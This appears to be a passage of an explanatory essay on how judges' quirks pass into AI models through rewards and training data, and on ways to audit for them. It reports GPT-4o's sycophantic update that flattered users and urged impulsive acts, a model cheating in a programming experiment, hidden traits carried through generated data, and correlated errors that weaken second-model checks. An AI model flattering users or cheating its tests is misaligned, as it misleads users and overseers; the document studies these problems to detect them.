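In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

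The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving more recent data and the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible because the covariance condition applies to the total reward, so sycophancy can grow when a developer adds a signal that favours it or weakens one that opposes it. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed.

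Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason the buttons might be risky. They conjecture that a preference for agreement is strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, as they do with the buttons, because they may believe the mistake in the question. Nobody has tested this directly.

OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the results of its general tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update. The users' approval was weak evidence that the model was sound, because a preference for being agreed with would have raised both their ratings and the training rewards.

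The case is evidence that a small change in the mix of rewards can change how a model responds to everyone who uses it. It is not a good example of one judge's idiosyncratic error, because many people like answers that agree with them.

### The goblins

A much odder preference spread through OpenAI's models in 2025 and 2026. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

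The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions told the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, the word appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in other responses.

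OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin.

OpenAI had applied the reward only during training for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. The company withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did.

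When OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. As a stopgap, the company told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

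OpenAI's measurements are stronger evidence for some parts of this story than for others.

| Part of the story | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The Nerdy reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of audited datasets | This reward made the habit grow |
| Spread to other settings | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions | The habit transferred from Nerdy training |
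| Spread to GPT-5.5 | Its training examples contained many of the creatures | Reusing models' answers as examples reinforced the habit |

The evidence for the origin is good because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the bonus. OpenAI didn't publish the bonus or the optimization pressure, so outsiders can't check whether the growth matches the formula. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. The preference might have come from a person, written instructions or a model that did the scoring.

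Transfer could explain the parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions, but so could something else that encouraged creatures in both settings. The clearest test would be to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward, which OpenAI does not report doing. OpenAI also does not say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused answers. If those answers raised the starting share of goblins and a similar reward then raised it further, the habit would have compounded as in the example with three rounds of training.

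### Why a habit leaves the setting where it began

Zhao and colleagues ran controlled experiments on two small models. They taught the models to mention goblins under various standing instructions, then tested them under others. They used example answers instead of rewards, so their method was closer to the reuse of answers in GPT-5.5's training than to the original Nerdy training.

One of the instructions began with the same words as OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When a model was trained to mention goblins under that instruction alone, it rarely mentioned them under others. Averaged over three personas, the trained model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the persona used in its training and 0.4% under others.

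The result was very different if the model had already learned to mention goblins with no special instructions. After a second round of training under a persona, it mentioned them in 72.8% of answers under that persona and 68.0% under others. Much of this came from the first round, which alone put goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other instructions. But the first round also made an unrelated habit spread more easily. When the second round taught sycophancy, the gap in sycophancy between the training persona and the others was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training.

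Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model has a default character, the ordinary helpful assistant, which influences how it behaves in every role. They expect training under instructions that evoke a role close to this character to change the model's behavior everywhere, while training in a more distant role mainly affects behavior in that role. Across 120 trained models, habits did stay more local when the training role was further from the default, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

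If OpenAI's much larger models work in a similar way, Nerdy training alone might not have spread the goblin habit, and an earlier trace of it in ordinary conversation could have helped. Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more readily than training on examples does. In the programming experiment, the model learned to cheat under one set of instructions and then cheated about as often under the others.

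Zhao and colleagues could limit a habit's spread to other instructions by penalising changes to the model's answers under its default instructions. In one model trained as "a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the share of answers with goblins under other instructions from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the share under the training instruction rose slightly. Such a penalty would have limited the spread of the Nerdy reward's quirk even if nobody had noticed the goblins.

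### Traits hidden in generated data

OpenAI could filter mentions of goblins out of its training data because they are easy to search for. But Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can also pass on a preference through data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. After this training, the student is more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

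A student model picks up a teacher model's preference from lists of numbers only if the two share a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Much of the effect comes from the few places in the lists where teachers with different preferences would have produced different numbers. If researchers leave those places out of the training, most of the effect disappears.

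Later tests showed that the effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues obtained it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of adjustable values added to a model and leaves the rest fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it was weak when the added set was too small or too large. It also depended on the model's instructions. In one case, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none.

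The inherited preference can also differ from the original. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with favourite colours, student models sometimes moved more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's own.

Ordinary text can carry hidden preferences too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased other texts, and filters removed any mention of its preference. Two of the five preferences passed strongly to the student, two passed weakly, and one showed no significant transfer. The experiment tested only one model, GPT-4.1 nano, and the filters might have missed subtle differences in meaning.

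These findings suggest that deleting every mention of goblins from a model's answers might not completely remove the preference if those answers are then used to train a closely related model. But the findings are not needed to explain GPT-5.5's habit, since its training examples explicitly mentioned the creatures.

A judge can pass on a hidden preference through scores alone. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had a model write lists of numbers or invented words while a judge scored them. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for a certain animal, and the first model learned only from the scores. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the first model's preference moved towards the judge's animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred a different animal. The effect disappeared in two versions where the researchers removed the difference between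 the two judges' scores from the reward.

The shifts were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animals the model named in its answers changed detectably in only two versions. When a different model acted as the judge, Kim and Choi detected no transfer. A developer might therefore block hidden preferences by using an unrelated model as the judge. That would not block an open preference such as the one for goblins, because any language model that sometimes mentions goblins can learn from the scores to mention them more often.

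## How can an encoded idiosyncrasy be detected?

A developer usually tests a model on cases left out of its training. If the same judge labelled both the training and test cases, the test measures how well the model agrees with that judge, and answers that reflect a quirk they share are marked correct.

Suppose a loan officer wrongly declines every restaurant owner and, through haste, 5% of other good applicants. The lender trains a model on the officer's files and tests it on 1,000 more of them. All 1,000 applicants would repay, and 20 of them own restaurants. The model approves everyone except the restaurant owners, so it agrees with the officer on those 20 and on about 931 of the other 980. The lender reports this agreement as an accuracy of 95.1%.

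In all 49 apparent errors, the model was right and the officer was careless. The model's 20 real errors count as successes, so its test result gets worse if a developer corrects them.

| | Agreement with the officer | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model that declines restaurant owners | 95.1% | 98% |
| Model that approves them | 93.1% | 100% |

Tests of reward models have the same limitation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that developers check a reward model against comparisons they set aside for testing. If the raters who made those comparisons share a bias with the raters who supplied the training data, the check can't reveal it.

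### Comparing judges with others and with themselves

The most direct way to detect an idiosyncrasy is to give the same files to several judges. If four colleagues approve the restaurant owners whom one officer declines, the habit stands out. But the files must include enough of the cases that the habit affects. If restaurant owners are 2% of applicants, a random set of 200 files would contain about four, so an auditor would do better to pick files that cover many occupations. Comparing judges also can't reveal a mistake that they all make.

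Low agreement does not always mean that somebody has a quirk. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Yet two annotators' ratings of meaning differed by at most one point 81.5% of the time.

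Showing a judge the same case twice helps distinguish a lasting habit from a one-time lapse. The same study showed annotators some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order so that anyone who favored whichever came first would give inconsistent answers. It also included pairs of identical responses to catch people who weren't paying attention. Researchers check people's agreement with themselves far less often than their agreement with each other, according to *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026).

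A judge can pass this test perfectly and still have idiosyncratic judgment. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator corrected grammatical analyses of medieval Latin documents. When a phrase recurred weeks or months later, the annotator chose the same part of speech for a word 99.3% of the time and always linked it to the same other word. According to the study, a second annotator might have decided differently, and consistency is easiest with stock phrases.

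An auditor therefore needs to consider an annotator's self-agreement and agreement with others separately. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that combines them into one reliability score, with an adjustable weight on each. At equal weights, an annotator who scores 0.95 for self-agreement and 0.55 for agreement with others gets 0.75, and so does one who scores 0.75 on both. The first annotator probably has strong personal habits, which a model would learn. The second is moderately inconsistent, and much of that inconsistency would average out. The tool also displays the two scores separately, which is more useful for finding a quirk.

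### Testing on people the model has never learned from

A developer can also train a model on some annotators' work and test it on other people's. If accuracy drops, the model may have learned habits peculiar to the first group.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, ran an early version of this test on three collections of examples that paid workers had written for training language models. In one collection, 84 people had written about 5,500 science questions, and one person had written 24% of them. The researchers set aside all the questions by five people, trained a model on the rest, and compared its accuracy on the set-aside questions with that of a model tested on a random selection of the same size. They did this for five groups of five people, and accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on the set-aside questions each time. In the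 other two collections, it fell in only about half of the trials.

A model may do worse on some people's questions because it is unfamiliar with their style or because the questions are harder. To test this, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved between 10% and 30% of that person's questions into the training data. A few more examples would help a model that was unfamiliar with the writer's style, but they shouldn't help much if the questions were hard. In two of the collections, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points. In the third, which had about 400,000 examples, it barely changed, so difficulty was the more likely explanation there.

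These workers wrote both the questions and the answers, so the models could learn many of their personal habits of wording. Annotators who only choose between two answers give a model fewer habits to learn, which may be why InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators left out of training nearly as well as those of annotators included in it.

The distinction has become routine in some more recent work. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) splits its data once by text and once by annotator, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares results for familiar and unfamiliar annotators. But developers still skip the test. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report of a research competition on annotator disagreement, acknowledges that every annotator in its test data also appeared in the training data.

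Overall accuracy can hide a narrow quirk, because a habit that affects 2% of cases can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. The results should therefore be broken down by type of case. If new annotators follow the same misguided instruction as the original ones, their labels will match the model's mistakes.

### Auditing the raters' state of mind

The effects of passing moods usually cancel out across many judgments, but they may not if working conditions affect many raters in the same way for months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort.

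If a fraction f of the comparisons come from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the increase is 3 percentage points, and collecting more comparisons under the same conditions doesn't reduce it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an increase from 50% to 53% gives comforting answers a score bonus of about 0.12, more than twice the bonus that sailing metaphors got from one sailing enthusiast among 40 annotators.

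A company could look for this in its own records by putting each rater's choices in chronological order and checking whether they drift during a session or after a run of distressing material. It could also check whether many raters shift at once, for instance after a policy change. The audit has to control for changes in topic, in the model that wrote the answers and in the raters' instructions, since any of these could cause drift. If choices stay stable after these adjustments, the hypothesis loses support. Outsiders can rarely run this audit because public datasets seldom record what else a rater had seen that day.

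Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a test of finished models. An auditor gives each model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety problems, and collects at least five answers to every prompt. One of the measures compares comfort with practical help:

(sentences that validate the user's feelings + 1) / (sentences that turn to advice or resources + 1)

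Training for general warmth would presumably raise this ratio on every subject, whereas if the hypothesis is right, the ratio should rise mainly on prompts about distress. Even a clear rise there would not show that strained raters were the cause, because a company might deliberately train its model to comfort people in distress.

This audit is still only a plan and has no results. The pilot would cover three versions of one open model and would only test whether the measures work. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and much less is known about people who compare answers.

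### Tracing a decision back to its labels

A developer can use an influence function to estimate which training examples caused a model's odd behavior. This requires only one trained model, whereas retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the technique to reward models. The developer first assembles a small set of trusted comparisons, known as a validation set. For every training comparison, the method then estimates how the reward model's error on the trusted set would change if that comparison counted slightly more in training:

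influence = −(∇L)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ describes how the error on the training comparison changes with each of the model's internal settings, and ∇L describes the same for the trusted set. H measures how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far one comparison can move the settings. A positive result means giving the comparison more weight would increase the model's error on the trusted set, so the comparison's label is worth rechecking.

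Min and colleagues tested this on 15,000 comparisons of helpful answers. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, then used the method to look for the reversed labels. Given a random pair of one altered and one unaltered label, the method rated the altered one as more suspicious 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test with labels altered to favour sycophantic answers, the figure was 71%.

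They also tried the method on the original human labels. People re-examined the 100 comparisons it ranked as most harmful, along with 100 chosen at random.

| | Wrong label | Right label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method made the search for errors more than three times as productive. But 38 of the 100 suspicious labels were right, so a developer who deleted them all would also lose good data.

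The trusted set largely determines what the method can find. To detect a bias towards length, Min and colleagues built a set in which the better answers were all concise. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but with a trusted set from a different source, the success rate fell from 80% to 62%. A developer who has never considered that a judge might favour sailing metaphors won't build a set that exposes that preference. If the judge with the quirk also labels the trusted set, the method will flag the colleagues who disagree. Tracing also won't find the source of a preference that a reward model inherited from its base model, because the preference didn't come from an annotator's label.

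### Breaking preferences into readable features

A developer looking for a quirk that nobody suspects needs a method that generates the candidates itself. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) built such a method in *What's in My Human Feedback?* and applied it to seven preference datasets.

The method first turns each of the two answers in a comparison into a long list of numbers that captures its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against pairs that weren't used to write it. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, after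 allowing for length.

The features captured a good part of what annotators wanted. They achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Of the explanations annotators gave for their choices, 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

In data from LMArena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers, refusing a request cut an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues examined these comparisons and found that users often preferred a harmful answer to a proper refusal. They then reversed the labels on 1,000 of the comparisons and retrained a reward model, which raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) without harming its other abilities.

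That preference was common among the users. To find preferences that differ from person to person, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator an individual weight for every feature. The spread of these weights measures something close to stable pattern noise. In one collection, annotators differed by far the most on paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

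Estimating one person's weights takes many comparisons by that person. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, also found lasting differences in how much people cared about features such as length, but participants had a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate anyone's weights well. Asking people about their priorities is not a good substitute, because survey answers in Chen's study were a poor guide to which concrete features people rewarded. Their written comments about length were more informative.

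This method can miss rare quirks too, because 32 features for an entire collection are unlikely to include one for sailing metaphors. It also can't detect a preference about something that never differs between the two answers. A developer who already suspects a feature can test it more directly by altering it in pairs of answers, or by checking a reward's scores for it, as OpenAI did with goblins.

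### How many decisions does someone have to review?

Once a model is in use, the lender can have people review a random sample of its decisions. If a fraction p of decisions contain a certain error, the chance that n random reviews include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the number of reviews is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when the error is rare. An error in 1 of every 10,000 decisions therefore takes about 30,000 reviews to find, though it would affect 500 people in 5 million decisions. If the error occurs only within a known 1% of cases, such as applicants from one occupation, its rate there is 1 in 100, and about 300 reviews of those cases are enough.

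This assumes that reviewers recognise the error when they see it and never raise a false alarm. Suppose they object to 1% of correct decisions.

| Cases reviewed | Reviews | Real errors expected | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all cases | 30,000 | 3 | 300 |
| Random sample of the known 1% | 300 | 3 | 3 |

In the first sample, three real errors would be hard to pick out from 300 false alarms. One example also isn't enough to show a pattern. The lender would need about 92,000 random reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing at least five errors of this kind. Random review is therefore a poor way to find rare quirks unless something else, such as a disagreement between judges, suggests where to look.

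Reviewers should decide before they see the original decision, which could influence them. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a second person labeled 32 records of AI agents at work without seeing the first person's labels. The two differed on 110 entries, and an examination of these led to changes in 17 of the first person's labels. The second reviewer had seen summaries of earlier results, so the review was not completely independent. Blind review takes little more effort than ordinary review and produces a list of disputed cases, but someone still has to settle them.

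A lender could compare the success rate of appeals across occupations. If 60% of restaurant owners' appeals succeed and only 10% of everybody else's do, the model probably misjudges restaurant owners. The comparison is less informative if the officer whose files trained the model hears the appeals, because that officer would reject the restaurant owners again. Applicants also need to know the real reason for a refusal, which Earnest's drop-down menu did not always offer. People the model wrongly favours have no reason to appeal, so appeals won't reveal an undeserved discount for lawyers.

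### Accepting some people at random

Reviewers and appeal panels can only offer another opinion about a rejected applicant. Approving some of these applicants produces facts.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a rare case in which a lender approved applications at random. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications this way, including many that it would normally have rejected. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way.

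Most of the company's refusals were therefore probably sound. Its past policies accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, and the random sample was otherwise typical, about 78% of the people it normally refused would have failed to keep up their payments and 22% would have repaid. Nobody could have estimated these figures without the random approvals.

A sample of this size can also expose a fairly common quirk. If 2% of the 1,967 applicants owned restaurants, there would be about 39 of them, and around 13 would repay at the average rate. If 37 did, the lender would have strong evidence that its model was wrong about restaurant owners. An occupation with one applicant in 50,000 would probably not appear in the sample. A lender that suspects its model misjudges a particular group can approve more of that group's applicants at random, just as it can direct reviews to a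 known 1% of cases.

Lenders hesitate to do this because bad loans are expensive, but testing a model only on accepted customers can lead them to underestimate how many of its loans will go bad. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the estimate from such a test was about 1.4% of the loans the model approved. When the model was applied to new applicants, about 21% of the loans it approved went bad.

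A cheaper proposed correction fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants with repeated guesses, based on an estimate of each person's risk. On Monedo's data, this predicted the model's real performance much better than a test on accepted customers alone. But the estimates can come from the lender's existing scorecard. If that scorecard underrates restaurant owners, the guesses will too, so the correction is better at measuring a model's overall accuracy than at finding its quirks.

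### Is a second model an independent check?

Having another model review every decision would cost far less than paying people to do it, but it helps only if the second model tends to be right where the first is wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

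Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This may overstate how much the models had in common, because if the human raters had an unusual taste in résumés, every model would appear to err in the same direction.

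In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms picked one of these models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested leading 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. They were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If each model errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

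probability that the second model repeats the first one's error = p + ρ(1 − p)

With p at 0.08 and ρ at 0.56, the second model repeats about 60% of the first model's errors. An independent checker of the same accuracy would repeat only 8%. A lender that investigated only the cases on which two such models disagreed would miss more than half of the first model's errors.

A checker that differs more from the model it checks isn't necessarily better. The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so most of their objections would be false alarms. Changing the type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built for making decisions. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared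 training, the wording of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the right answers.

One officer's quirk is somewhat easier to detect than these figures suggest. A general language model has probably never been trained on the officer's files, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reproduce a private dislike of restaurants, and its disagreement could be a useful warning. It is much more likely to reproduce a prejudice that is common in what people write. A second model trained on the same officer's decisions would not help detect either the quirk or the common prejudice.

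*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends checking a panel of models against a small set of trusted answers to find out which mistakes they share. For loans, repayment records can supply those answers.

### Quirk or expertise?

Methods that compare judges find people who differ from their colleagues, but some of those people are right. An officer who declines restaurant owners may have noticed something that others miss, and without outcome data, that officer's record can look the same as a prejudiced officer's.

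A majority vote may be weak evidence of which side is right. Suppose ten experts are each right 80% of the time, and nine of them disagree with the tenth. If their errors are independent and neither answer was more likely beforehand, the odds that the nine are right are 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. If the nine all learned the same rule from the same teacher, they count as one opinion, and the odds are even.

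Statistical methods can help when several people share the unusual view. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups, which protects a minority with a consistent view. A lone expert whose background resembles everyone else's has no such group, so their labels may look like noise.

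Other methods assume in advance whose judgment is correct. In one simulation, Min and colleagues used influence functions to help a novice annotator, Bob, weigh the qualities of an answer more like an expert, Alice. Bob's agreement with Alice's choices rose by 15.8%. This counted as an improvement because the researchers had defined Alice as the expert. If Alice had had an idiosyncrasy, the same procedure would have taught it to Bob.

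Reading the cases behind a pattern can sometimes explain it. Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points in one collection of comparisons. When they read the comparisons, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators had good reason to prefer the other answer. The pattern had looked like hostility to environmental concerns, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Although the annotators' choices were reasonable, a reward model could still learn from them to mark down sustainability when it is relevant.

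An auditor can also ask a judge to explain a habit, then test the explanation on cases where it doesn't apply. Suppose the officer says that restaurants are risky because their income collapses in winter. The auditor gives the officer a mix of ordinary files and files for restaurants with steady year-round catering contracts. If the officer approves the restaurants with contracts, the stated reason is probably the real one, and the lender can check whether winter income does predict missed payments. If the officer still declines them, the habit doesn't depend on the stated reason.

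Failing this test doesn't prove that the habit is wrong, because skilled people can't always explain what they notice. A lender can eventually find out by approving some restaurant owners and waiting to see whether they repay. No such experiment exists for an annotator who prefers paragraphs to lists. Whether that preference is an error depends on what the developer asked the annotator to do.
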